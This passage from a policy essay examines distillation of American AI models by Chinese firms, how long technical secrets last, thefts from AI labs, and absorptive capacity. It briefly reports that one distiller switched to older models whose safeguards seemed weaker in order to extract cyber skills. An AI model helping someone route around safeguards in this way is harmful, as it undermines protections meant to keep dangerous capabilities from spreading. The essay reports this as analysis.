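Not every exchange became training data. Zhipu used most of its exchanges to clean up answers it had already collected, and Alibaba also used Claude to help develop its own research software. According to Anthropic, Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their customers' questions to Claude, returned its answers as their own, and saved some of these exchanges for training. But the counts leave out conversations that companies bought from resellers and any that Anthropic missed.

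Even the February total is large for distillation. Lambert estimated that 16 million exchanges contain between 150 and 400 billion tokens, according to CNAS. Epoch AI thinks that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill R1.

The American government made similar accusations in September, when the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published an advisory naming DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The advisory said the companies had distilled billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns*. If Lambert's estimate is even roughly right, the real total must be far higher. The agencies also objected that DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 leaves out the true cost of the distilled data.

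The advisory went further, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategies, as quoted by CyberScoop. The number of tokens cannot establish that, because a company could collect billions of them and still owe most of its progress to its own engineers.

Anthropic competes with these companies and supports tighter export controls on chips, and the American agencies also have an interest in the matter, so Chinese documents are a useful check. *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, published in The Straits Times in November 2026, describes a Reuters review of more than 300 academic papers, patents, job advertisements and other records. In one paper from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and trained Qwen2.5-72B on the resulting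 10,750 examples in Chinese and English. In 2025 Alibaba's own researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models.

These papers leave little doubt that Chinese developers train on American models' answers. But the papers describe thousands of examples, and we still depend on Anthropic and the American government for evidence of campaigns involving many millions.

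### Does distillation close half of the gap?

The Institute for Progress, another Washington think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half of the gap between American and Chinese models. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that covers risks from AI, explained the reasoning in a podcast. China has so much less computing power than the United States that its models should be about 13 months behind, but they trail by only about six and a half. On this account, distillation makes up the difference and helps Chinese companies as much as having four times as many chips would.

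These figures fit a simple rule, in which each doubling of computing power is worth the same number of months:

lag = m × log₂ R

Here R is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, which 80,000 Hours puts at about 16, and m is the number of months per doubling. Sixteen is four doublings, so a lag of 13 months makes m equal to 3.25. If China had four times as many chips, R would be 4, which is two doublings, and the lag would be 6.5 months.

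The weakness of this reasoning is that it estimates the effect of distillation by subtraction. Chinese companies may also have caught up by inventing more efficient methods, reading American papers or hiring experienced people. If the estimate does not measure these effects separately, it attributes them to distillation.

The answer also depends heavily on the starting figures. Epoch AI compared companies instead of countries and used a ratio of about ten. With the same value of m, that ratio predicts a lag of 10.8 months, which leaves 4.3 months for distillation to explain instead of 6.5. The actual lag is uncertain too. Epoch AI has measured gaps of four to 14 months since 2023, and the 14-month gap left nothing for distillation to explain.

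Directly testing how much distillation helps would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS points out that outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and that the training runs would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of distillation. Chinese models come closest to American ones in areas such as programming. This may be because good answers in those areas are easy to learn from, but it may also be because Chinese companies concentrated on programming, which customers pay for.

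CNAS still thinks distillation must be valuable, because otherwise it would be strange for competitive companies to put so much effort into it. This is a reasonable argument that distillation helps, but it doesn't show how much, because companies also put a lot of effort into things that save them a few weeks.

Toner was more doubtful. She told the Senate that public information did not show how much distillation contributed, and thought it was unlikely to be the only or even the main reason Chinese companies could follow American ones so quickly. She said several other factors mattered at least as much. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says distillation can improve a model only to a limited extent. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed, but two people familiar with Chinese developers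 called it one factor among several.

Toner and the Institute for Progress could both be right. Suppose Chinese companies would be 13 months behind without distillation and are six and a half months behind with it. Distillation would then help them greatly, by halving the gap. But to be only 13 months behind without it, they would still need chips, skilled engineers and good methods of their own.

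The estimate of one half is therefore plausible, but I would not put much weight on the exact figure.

 Sokhansanj (2026), in *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, argued that policymakers should ask how much distillation contributes before they settle on new restrictions.

### How China has replied

Chinese officials have denied the accusations and defended the practice. In July 2026 American officials accused Moonshot of distilling leading American models to build Kimi K3. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim that Chinese companies had distilled American models, and added that distillation was widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*). The papers Reuters found are hard to reconcile with that denial. At talks in Chengdu the same month, Chinese regulators called distillation a standard technique and said they were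 open to acting against cases of intellectual-property theft, but made no concrete commitments.

DeepSeek gave a narrower reply when *Nature* published the R1 paper in 2025. It acknowledged that the web pages in its training data contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately included such answers in the last stage of training its base model. A model may therefore learn some things from competitors' models without its developer querying them, because their users post the answers online.

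The defense of distillation is stronger than the denial. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao Qian, who works on AI governance at Tsinghua University, described it as a widely used technique with an unclear legal status, and noted that American companies have used similar methods among themselves. Xiao thought Washington had turned a technical dispute into a national security issue. But a Chinese company learns just as much from distillation whether or not the practice is fair.

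Americans have learned from Chinese models in the same way. The American start-up Thinking Machines used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to generate early training data for its Inkling model, according to a South China Morning Post story cited in Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026). This was legal because Kimi K2.5 is an open-weight model. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* points out that the start-up could not have used GPT or Claude this way. If Moonshot did train on Claude, some of Claude's skills may have reached an American competitor through a Chinese model.

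### Why ByteDance reportedly stopped

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, has reportedly stopped distilling other developers' models. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, told the company's AI division not to do so. According to AI Under Heaven, ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's models before it banned the distillation of closed models in 2023.

Reports differ on Zhang's reasons. The Information reported that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. The Chinese outlet LatePost paraphrased Zhang as saying that distillation only reproduced what Claude could already do, so it might help ByteDance keep closing the gap but was unlikely to put it ahead. Both could be true, and a company that depends on foreign markets has good reason to give the second explanation in public.

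Zhang's reported argument resembles Miller's about Soviet chips, but Soviet engineers had orders not to deviate from the original, while Chinese AI companies combine answers from American models with their own designs. DeepSeek has invented methods that Americans now use. Distillation might even help a company overtake its rivals later, if it uses the computing power it saves for original research.

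Zhang acknowledged that ByteDance was falling behind because it had given up distillation, which the company can accept because it has other income. Its progress over the next few years could be useful evidence of how much distillation matters, although its models will also differ from its competitors' for other reasons.

### Can American companies stop it?

American companies have started to make distillation harder. Anthropic's Claude now gives a summary of its reasoning instead of the full text, which makes its answers less useful for training other models. Anthropic also blocks requests that look like distillation, has begun charging for requests that Claude refuses for that reason, and requires some customers to prove who they are.

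Anthropic claims that its new measures have cut the amount of data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent, and might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. The company is the only source for both figures, and it can measure only the distillation it detects, so the actual reduction may be smaller. Anthropic also cautions that the effect might not last.

Even a fall of 99 percent might leave enough exchanges to be useful. One percent of the 190 million exchanges in the September report is 1.9 million. At about 9,400 tokens each, the lower end of Lambert's estimate, these would contain about 18 billion tokens, more than four times what Epoch AI thinks is enough to distill R1. The measures have not necessarily failed, because newer skills may take far more data and a student model learns less from summaries than from full reasoning. But we cannot judge from the percentage alone how much harder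 it has become to train a good student.

Distillers blocked by one company may also turn to another. Anthropic reports that Zhipu gave up trying to learn cyber skills from Claude Fable, Anthropic's most capable model on general sale, and turned to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because their safeguards seemed weaker. Chinese companies can also buy records of other people's conversations with AI models. And once one Chinese company releases an open-weight model with the skills it learned, the others can distill that model.

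### A flow that depends on selling access

A chipmaker gives up control of each chip it sells, but a company that sells access to an AI model keeps the weights on computers it controls, answers each request separately and can stop at any time. In Romer's terms, the model's answers are excludable until someone records them. The flow of knowledge to rivals therefore depends on the leader continuing to sell access, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the flow is automatic.

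Frontier labs depend on selling access to their models, so withdrawing that access is expensive. Toner warned that measures against distillation will probably block some legitimate customers as well. If one lab withdraws its best model, its competitors can take its customers, and distillers can use the competitors' models instead. Unless the leading labs act together, or the government makes them, some of their models' capabilities will probably keep reaching China.

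Distillers can also start querying a new model very soon after it goes on sale. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to it within 24 hours. MiniMax still had to train its own model on the answers, which can take months and requires a lot of chips.

Rivals cannot distill a model before it is on sale. Anthropic has seen no attempts to distill Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it does not offer to the general public. A lab that kept a new model to itself for six months would delay distillation by six months and could use the model for its own research in the meantime, but it would give up six months of sales.

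## How technical secrets end: leaks, theft and independent discovery

A lab that keeps a new model off the market still has to stop rivals from finding out how it built the model. The argument's fifth premise is that no lab can do this for long, because people leak secrets, spies steal them and other researchers make the same discoveries. Secrets do end in all of these ways, but they can last anywhere from months to decades, depending largely on what they are and who wants them.

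### Three endings

- Someone discloses or steals the secret. An employee may sell it, mention it to a friend or take it to a new job, and a spy or hacker may copy it.
- A rival finds it alone. In 1973 Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, invented the encryption method now called RSA. GCHQ kept it secret, but three researchers at MIT invented it again in 1977 without knowing about his work.
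- A rival sees that the thing is possible and works out how. A product on sale or a successful test may be all it needs.

Of the three, only leaks depend directly on a country's openness. GCHQ would have lost its monopoly on the encryption method now called RSA in 1977 even if Britain had never let anyone leave, because researchers at MIT discovered it independently.

FAS's *Security Classification of Information*, a guide to American secrecy rules on the website of the Federation of American Scientists, explains how long classification can protect a lead. In simplified form, the lead lasts until the earliest of several events:

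L = min(T₁, T₂, T₃)

A technical secret lasts until someone leaks or steals it, a rival discovers it independently, or its owner releases it, whichever comes first. Suppose spies would need one year to get a secret and a rival's scientists would need three years to discover it. Perfect security would then keep the secret for two more years. If the scientists needed only six months, perfect security would add no time.

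Researchers can reveal that a subject is important by ceasing to publish on it. OSTI's *Espionage and the Manhattan Project* (1995), a history from the US Department of Energy, describes how the Soviet physicist Georgii Flerov noticed that British and American papers on nuclear fission had suddenly become scarce. In April 1942 he warned Stalin in a letter. An AI company that stops publishing on one subject may likewise show its competitors which research to pursue.

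### One year, five years or longer?

In a report to the Secretary of Defense, the Task Force on Secrecy said that classified information was unlikely to stay secure for as long as five years (Defense Science Board, 1970). It thought it more reasonable to assume that others would know the information in as little as one year.

The panel was less pessimistic in the body of the report. It guessed, in its own word, that tightly controlled information would stay secret for perhaps five years on average, but advised against relying on more than one year for vital information. People who quote one year as the normal life of a secret are therefore misreading a cautious planning assumption.

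The panel gave examples but no systematic count. It noted that the Soviet Union quickly learned about the wartime atomic bomb project, and that neither Britain nor China was "long delayed" in developing hydrogen bombs, despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy. But the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952, Britain in 1957 and China in 1967. China's 15-year delay was long, given that the panel thought even five years unlikely. China's scientists did work quickly once they could, and tested their hydrogen bomb less than three years after their first atomic one.

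Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the Second World War, rejected the claim that no secret keeps for long, telling newspaper editors in 1948 that it "flies in the face of the facts". His evidence, according to FAS, was the detection of submarines with pulses, which the United States had worked on for years and kept secret. Bush thought this secrecy was very fortunate for the war effort.

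Bush's evidence was no more systematic than the panel's. He also spoke before the public knew how badly security had failed at Los Alamos, since the physicist Klaus Fuchs did not confess to spying until 1950.

The Manhattan Project supports both sides of the question, because its secrecy worked better against some rivals than others. OSTI reports that no German or Japanese spy got into the project, although physicists in Germany heard rumors. Soviet spies got into Los Alamos and several other sites. The Soviet Union did better mostly because it had many sympathizers in America and Britain, and most of those who helped it volunteered.

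The Defense Science Board also thought nobody had ever managed to hide a truly important discovery, such as the fact that an atomic bomb works. But it considered detailed drawings and special manufacturing techniques well worth protecting, and proposed cutting the amount of classified technical information by perhaps 90 percent so that officials could guard the rest properly.

### How soon competitors find out

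The evidence on companies is better. The economist Edwin Mansfield (1985) collected data from 100 American firms on how quickly their technical information reached rivals. On average, rivals learned of a decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months, and had details of how it worked within about a year.

Some of this information gets out because engineers give it to each other. For *Cooperation Between Rivals*, Eric von Hippel interviewed managers at American steel minimills, which make steel mostly from scrap. He found that engineers at competing companies often traded know-how and expected help in return. The economist Evgenii Fadeev argues that firms have a good deal of control over such flows, sharing knowledge selectively with suppliers, customers and other partners, and that they have done so much less over time. Some apparent leaks may therefore be deliberate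 exchanges, which a company can end if it stops trusting its partner.

A rival that knows about a product must also learn how to make it. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* summarized an earlier study of 48 new products in chemicals, drugs, electronics and machinery. Legal imitation cost about 65 percent as much as the original innovation and took about 70 percent as long. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that its patents did not reveal.

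The two studies together show why the timing of a leak matters. Suppose a company puts a product on sale four years after deciding to develop it, and an imitator needs 70 percent as long, or 2.8 years. If the imitator learns the details a year after the launch and starts then, it will finish 3.8 years behind. If it hears about the project 15 months after the decision and starts at once, it could finish about a month after the launch. In practice it would probably take longer, because it would have only a rumor to work from and no product to study.

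A year of secrecy is of limited use to a company that sells the same chemical for 20 years. It matters far more in AI, where most estimates put the American lead at about a year or less. If AI companies could keep their methods secret for as long as Mansfield's firms did, a Chinese competitor would often learn of a method only after its inventor had moved on to a better one.

### How much time did spies save the Soviet Union?

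The Soviet atomic bomb is the best-known case of a stolen secret. *Notes on Dark Sun*, which discusses a history of the hydrogen bomb, cites a Soviet physicist who found about 10,000 pages of reports in the safes of the secret police after the war, most of them classified American documents. The spy Klaus Fuchs supplied a sketch of the American bomb with its important dimensions. The bomb the Soviet Union tested in August 1949 was nearly identical to the first American one.

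OSTI estimates that espionage probably saved the Soviet Union at least 12 to 18 months. FAS mentions estimates of about two years. The historian David Holloway, whose book is the subject of Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), reported that, according to the best estimates, the Soviet Union would have built a bomb in 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American one. That is between 16 months and a little over three years after the actual test in August 1949.

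Others had predicted a similar date before anyone knew about the spies. According to Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, who later chaired the Task Force on Secrecy, predicted in 1946 that another country would need about five years to build an atomic bomb. Gordin notes that none of the American forecasts explicitly accounted for Soviet espionage, so Bethe and Seitz's may have been a good forecast for a Soviet Union without spies.

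But Gordin also gives a reason to doubt that stolen designs saved so much time. What slowed the Soviet program most was a shortage of uranium, ruined heavy industry and the needs of civilians. An American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and Soviet physicists had already begun working out the physics during the war. The date of the first test depended on whichever took longer:

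T = max(D, M)

Here D is the date the physicists have a working design, and M is the date the factories have made enough plutonium. If the plutonium was not ready until 1949, getting the design in 1945 rather than 1948 would not have brought the test forward.

Espionage could have affected M as well. The reports in the safes described reactors and uranium separation plants, and Igor Kurchatov, the program's scientific head, wrote that intelligence had let him bypass many laborious stages of the work. It therefore seems likely that espionage saved the program one or two years, although nobody can know for certain how long it would have taken without Fuchs.

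The Soviet leaders were also slow to use the information they had. Their intelligence service learned of the British bomb project in September 1941. According to Carnegie Quarterly, Lavrentii Beria, the head of the secret police, suspected the reports were a trick to make the Soviet Union waste money. Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his information came from, so he presented it as suggestions for research, which they carried out themselves. Stalin did not tell him to ask for whatever he liked until after Hiroshima.

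By the summer of 1945, the Soviet Union was months behind the United States in its knowledge of much of the atomic bomb's design, but it took four more years to build one, even with hundreds of thousands of people working on the problem.

### East Germany's informants in the West

East Germany spied on ordinary industries for decades, which allows a more systematic test. Meyersson and Glitz (2017), in *Industrial Espionage and Productivity*, assembled all the information that informants supplied to East Germany's foreign intelligence service between 1970 and 1989 and matched it to economic sectors. They then examined whether the productivity gap with West Germany narrowed more in sectors that received more information. Their measure was total factor productivity, a sector's output from a given amount of labor and capital.

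The gap did narrow more in those sectors. It shrank by 7.3 percentage points in a sector that received one standard deviation more information, according to ITIF's *Cold War Productivity Gap Between East and West Germany Would Have Been* (2022). In the published version, *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (2020), Glitz and Meyersson estimated that East German productivity relative to West German would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War without espionage. For example, if East German productivity had been 50 percent of the West German level with espionage, it would have been about 43 percent without it.

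The estimated return on East Germany's spying is large, but after twenty years of it the country was still well behind. The estimate could also be too high if the government sent its spies after technology for industries it was already planning to improve.

Most of the gain came from relatively few high-quality pieces of information, and the effect was larger in sectors that were already close to the West German frontier. Both results are worrying for frontier labs, because some of their secrets fit into a sentence and their Chinese competitors are much closer to them than most East German factories were to West German ones.

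### Thefts from AI companies

In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023. The hacker read an online forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology, but did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its employees and board but not the public or the FBI, because it thought the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. Outsiders cannot tell what the hacker learned or whether anyone else saw it.

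Prosecutors showed that Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described the chips and software that Google uses to train AI models. During this time Ding was also working with two technology companies in China, one of which he had founded. In January 2026 a jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets.

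Google did not discover Ding's uploads until December 2023, so its security failed for more than a year. It is less clear that China gained much. The verdict established what Ding took and what he intended, but no Chinese system is publicly known to have resulted from the theft. His files were about running large numbers of specialized chips, and a company without such chips would have had to build them first.

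Some secrets also reach the press. Four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, the newsletter SemiAnalysis published what it said were the model's size, structure and training cost, which OpenAI had withheld. OpenAI has never confirmed the figures.

There is no public case of anyone stealing the weights of a leading American model from its developer. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways an attacker might get them and described five levels of security. A company at the first level can stop amateurs, while one at the fifth could withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND thought companies would need government help and years of further research to reach the fifth level.

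Security has improved since then, although probably not enough to keep out a determined state. In May 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its most capable model. They included limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model's weights. The weights are a large file, so slowing the transfer gives the company more time to notice a theft. Anthropic said these protections were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states that specifically targeted it.

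These measures mostly protect weights. A limit on outgoing data does nothing about an employee who remembers a training method.

### Secrets that leak in conversation

In "Lock Down the Labs", Aschenbrenner argued that much of the leakage requires no spy. He wrote that thousands of people had access to the most important secrets, with almost no background checks or internal barriers, and that researchers talked about them at parties in San Francisco. A Chinese company could also offer one of them a fortune to change jobs.

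The government's experience with classified projects makes this plausible. FAS describes a formula in which the chance that an adversary obtains a secret through spies rises in proportion to the number of people who know it. The chance that outsiders overhear it seems to rise with the square of that number, because each person has more colleagues to talk to. If a project grows from 100 people to 1,000, the risk from spies would be ten times higher and the risk from careless talk 100 times higher. According to the formula, conversations between colleagues in insecure places are a major source of leaks. But the formula relies on rough assumptions, and a lab can limit how many people know a secret by telling each employee less.

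Aschenbrenner argued that AI labs could protect their secrets much better if they tried, and that the secrets were worth the trouble. He pointed to quantitative trading firms, which keep profitable strategies secret even though an employee could give one away in an hour's conversation. He estimated that American labs would soon have methods worth as much to China as having 10 to 100 times more computing power. Without better security, he expected the labs to leak the key breakthroughs within 12 to 24 months.

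Aschenbrenner made this prediction in June 2024. Chinese models have become much better since then, but this can't confirm it, because outsiders would see much the same evidence whether Chinese laboratories stole the techniques or discovered them independently. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and could describe its security from experience, but he had no comparable knowledge of what Chinese laboratories were receiving.

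### Rivals who learned that it could be done

OpenAI's o1 is a good test of independent discovery. When OpenAI released a preview in September 2024, it explained only the general idea. It had used reinforcement learning to train the model to reason before answering, and the results improved with more training and more time to reason. OpenAI did not publish the method and hid the model's full reasoning from users, but competitors still released their own reasoning models within months.

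| Reasoning model | Developer | Release | Days after o1-preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Lite-Preview | DeepSeek | November 20, 2024 | 69 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Alibaba | November 28, 2024 | 77 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Google | December 19, 2024 | 98 |
| R1 | DeepSeek | January 20, 2025 | 130 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February 24, 2025 | 165 |

If gossip had been the main route, Anthropic would probably have been quicker than DeepSeek, since its researchers live among OpenAI's in San Francisco. Release dates are only a rough guide, because a company may finish a model and wait to release it, but they give little reason to think that gossip explains much.

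DeepSeek was probably already working toward a reasoning model like o1 when OpenAI announced it. It had published its reinforcement learning method for mathematics seven months earlier, in February 2024. DeepSeek then learned from OpenAI's announcement that the approach was worth a much larger effort. Answers from OpenAI's models may also have helped, though DeepSeek could not simply have copied the reasoning that OpenAI kept hidden.

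OpenAI also kept its secret for longer than the table shows. Reuters reported in November 2023 that OpenAI was working on a project called Q*, which some of its staff considered a breakthrough in reasoning. OpenAI therefore had at least ten months before it released the preview, and the report told competitors little about how to copy the work. The lead began to shrink quickly once OpenAI chose to sell a product.

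Something similar happened with AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, which won an international competition in November 2020 by a huge margin. DeepMind gave a short talk on its approach but had not yet published a full description or code. Using hints from the talk and its own ideas, a group at the University of Washington built a similar system called RoseTTAFold. The group posted a paper in June 2021, and *Science* published it in July, a little over seven months after the competition. DeepMind published its own paper and code at the same time.

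RoseTTAFold was almost as accurate as AlphaFold 2. The group that built it had worked on protein structure for decades and trained it on data from public databases. This is strong evidence that experts with the right data can follow soon after a demonstration. But these experts were academics in the same open field, so their success is little help in estimating how quickly someone could rebuild a system that depends on private data and tens of thousands of chips.

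### How much private technique matters

Even if a lab could keep its methods secret, they might not be what keeps it ahead. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, studied 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice test, and estimated what accounted for the differences:

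ln(y / (1 − y)) = b + 0.79 log₁₀ C + t + d + e

Here y is a model's score, C is the compute used to train it, and b is a constant. The term t is progress shared by all developers, d is the developer's own advantage (the "secret sauce"), and e is whatever is specific to the model. A model that scored 50 percent would score about 69 percent with ten times the compute, or about 59 percent with a secret method that tripled the value of its compute.

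Private technique made a difference. Some developers got up to 61 times as much out of their compute as others, mostly with smaller models. But the compute used for the best models grew about 5,000-fold over the period. Mertens and colleagues attributed 80 to 90 percent of performance at the frontier to compute, and concluded that no company or country is likely to stay ahead without better access to it.

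If this study is right, a rival that steals a frontier lab's methods will still be behind unless it also has the chips. The methods are still valuable to a company that is short of chips, because they partly substitute for them. Aschenbrenner's estimate and this study therefore conflict less than they seem to.

The study probably understates what secrets are worth to the leader. If OpenAI invents a method and everyone has it six months later, most of the benefit will appear as shared progress. The data also end in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new. OpenAI does not disclose how much compute it used for GPT-4.5, the best model in the final period, so that figure is an estimate. Besides technique, d includes the effects of good data and teacher models, so some of what looks like secret technique may be distillation. Microsoft, which had the highest efficiency of any major developer,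 trained its small Phi models partly on text from OpenAI's models.

### What secrecy costs a laboratory

The Defense Science Board thought classification slowed American research by keeping useful information from researchers and stifling criticism of their work. As examples of the benefits of openness, it noted that the American lead in microwave electronics and computers grew after the government released its wartime research in 1946, and that work on civilian reactors sped up after the government declassified the subject in the mid-1950s. These fields would probably have grown after the war anyway, so the examples are suggestive at best.

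During the war, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, wanted each scientist at Los Alamos to know only what his own job required. But Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's director, held weekly meetings where scientists from different groups discussed the whole problem of building the bomb, because he thought they would solve it faster. Those scientists included Klaus Fuchs, who was spying for the Soviet Union.

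An AI lab faces the same choice with its internal forums. The discussions that the hacker read at OpenAI presumably existed because they were useful, and researchers split into sealed teams might repeat each other's failed experiments. If secrecy slows a lab by a tenth, the lab loses more than a month of progress each year. That loss is worth accepting if it keeps a rival six months further behind, but not if the rival would have made the same discoveries within weeks.

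Secrecy also hurts recruitment. The Defense Science Board found that laboratories doing highly classified work had increasing trouble attracting the best scientists, and one member predicted that weapons research would be little better than mediocre within a decade. Frontier labs can offset this with very high pay, but researchers build their reputations by publishing. A former Google DeepMind employee told the Financial Times in 2025 that not being able to publish was a career killer. Researchers who leave because they can't publish take their knowledge of the lab's secrets with them.

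## What a rival needs before it can use what it learns

A leaked method is worth little to a rival that cannot use it. The argument's sixth premise is that the rival has absorptive capacity, so it can soon put whatever it learns into practice. The leading Chinese AI companies have most of the necessary skill but are short of chips.

### Doing research in order to learn

Cohen and Levinthal (1990), in *Absorptive Capacity*, argued that a firm must do research of its own before it can understand what others have found. They were objecting to the usual view among economists, that spillovers give firms a reason to do less research because competitors get some of the benefit without paying. They thought that a firm's absorptive capacity, meaning its ability to recognize and use outside knowledge, depended largely on what it already knew. In one experiment they cited, students who knew the programming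 language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much better than students who were learning to program for the first time.

Research therefore gives a firm new knowledge and also makes it better at learning from others. In simplified form:

K = R + a(S + E)

Here K is the knowledge a firm gains, R is the knowledge its own research produces, S is the knowledge that leaks from its competitors, and E is the knowledge available from universities and government laboratories. The firm's absorptive capacity, a, lies between 0 and 1 and rises with R. Suppose outsiders produce 100 units of useful knowledge. A firm that produces 5 units itself and can absorb a tenth of the outside knowledge gains 15 units. If it doubles its own research to 10 units and can then absorb a fifth of the outside knowledge, it gains 30.

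Cohen and Levinthal could not measure absorptive capacity directly, so they looked at research spending in 1,719 business units of American manufacturers between 1975 and 1977. They expected firms to spend more where outside knowledge was harder to use, and assumed that basic science was harder to use than applied science because it is less aimed at a firm's needs. Spending responded more to the relevance of basic science than to that of applied science. In chemicals and electrical equipment, firms even seemed to spend more on research where knowledge spilled over more easily, though not all the estimates were statistically significant.

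A later test, *R&D/Returns Causality*, disputed this explanation. It found that some firms benefit more than others from rivals' research, but that a firm does not increase this benefit by spending more on its own research. If that is right, a government can't create absorptive capacity just by paying for research. Both accounts imply that the same leaked method can be very useful to one firm and almost useless to another.

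Cohen and Levinthal argued that hiring an expert does not solve the problem immediately either, because new staff need time to learn how a firm works, and one expert achieves little if colleagues lack the background to follow. They also warned of "lockout", in which a firm that stops investing in a fast-moving field can no longer tell which developments matter, and may never catch up.

A country without companies like DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would get far less than China does from the same American paper or rumor.

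### Why stolen designs did not give China the F-22

Absorptive capacity also includes laboratories, tools and factories. Gilli and Gilli (2019), in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet*, argued that modern weapons require so much of all three that imitation is no longer the shortcut it once was. In their comparison, Germany quickly imitated the British battleship Dreadnought before the First World War, while China had not managed to match the American F-22 stealth fighter by 2018, even though it had advantages that Germany lacked, including large foreign investment and extensive cyber espionage.

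The Gillis attribute this to complexity. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. The F-4, which first flew in 1958, had 1,000 lines of code, and the F-22 has 1.7 million. Each part has to work with the others, and small errors can ruin the whole aircraft. Three screw heads that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch are enough to reduce an aircraft's stealth.

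Civilian industry also used to be better preparation for making weapons. Rolls-Royce, then a carmaker, was delivering reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them in the First World War. Building today's fighters requires test facilities, machine tools and skills that few civilian companies need.

A spy ring led by John Walker, an American naval officer, helped the Soviet Union learn how the United States made quieter submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union bought suitable machines from Toshiba Machine in Japan, with controllers from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The sale broke Western export rules, and American officials blamed it for quieter Soviet submarines.

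In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way to Military-Technological Superiority* (2019), Mauro Gilli argued that wanting a technology does not give a country the experience needed to build it. He was answering political scientists, who often told the Gillis that a country with enough political will would find a way to do so. China, he said, had worked on fighter engines since the 1980s and spent more than $20 billion on aircraft engines in a decade, yet its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

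Other replies are harder to answer. Robert Farley pointed out in The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) that export controls and intellectual property law also limit what China can get, so policy as well as complexity may contribute to the delay. He added that the Gillis said little about the arms trade, in which countries sell technology willingly. Farley had also noted that China was ahead of every country except the United States in stealth, as the Gillis acknowledged in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019).

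China has done better with military technology overall than with engines. MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022) attributes most of the Chinese military's current capabilities to absorbing foreign technology, although it lists the difficulty of copying advanced technology as a limit. Trimble writes in *The Weekly Debrief* that China has deployed an air-to-air missile with a longer range than Raytheon's most advanced one, and that it fielded a maneuvering hypersonic weapon before the United States did.

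The Gillis therefore make a strong case that stolen designs do not soon become working weapons, but a much weaker case that China will stay behind. China's J-20 stealth fighter entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22. Military aircraft are also an imperfect comparison for AI, because Chinese models trail American ones by months. An AI company with the necessary chips can test a change to a model far sooner than an aircraft maker can test a new engine.

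### Ding on using a technology widely

A country can have a technology and still get little out of it. *China studied US stealth aircraft and learned the wrong lessons* (Military Times, June 2026) reported an American Air Force analysis which found that China gave too much credit to stealth technology itself. The analysis attributed American success to using stealth as one part of a coordinated air campaign. The Air Force is not a neutral judge of its own methods, but the distinction is reasonable.

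Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, makes a similar distinction for whole economies. He told The Wire China that technological change has three phases: invention, the first breakthrough; innovation, its first practical use; and diffusion, its spread among users. He uses "diffusion" to mean adoption within a country, such as when a small firm in Iowa starts using a tool that a leading laboratory developed. Ding thinks this phase matters most for "general purpose technologies" like electricity, which eventually change many industries.

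One of his cases is the United States between 1870 and 1914. Britain and Germany were ahead in science, and Americans did not necessarily make the best machines. But American manufacturers widely adopted machine tools that cut metal and wood precisely enough to make interchangeable parts, so the owner of a broken rifle could buy just the part that had failed. Makers of sewing machines and bicycles used the same system, and the United States overtook Britain as the leading economy.

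Ding thought China was weak at this kind of adoption. China ranked around tenth on indicators of innovation, but its average rank on indicators of diffusion was closer to the forties. He counted 159 American universities with at least one researcher who had published at an established AI conference, and only 29 Chinese ones. These figures predate the recent growth in Chinese AI research and the popularity of cheap Chinese open-weight models, so these gaps may now be smaller.

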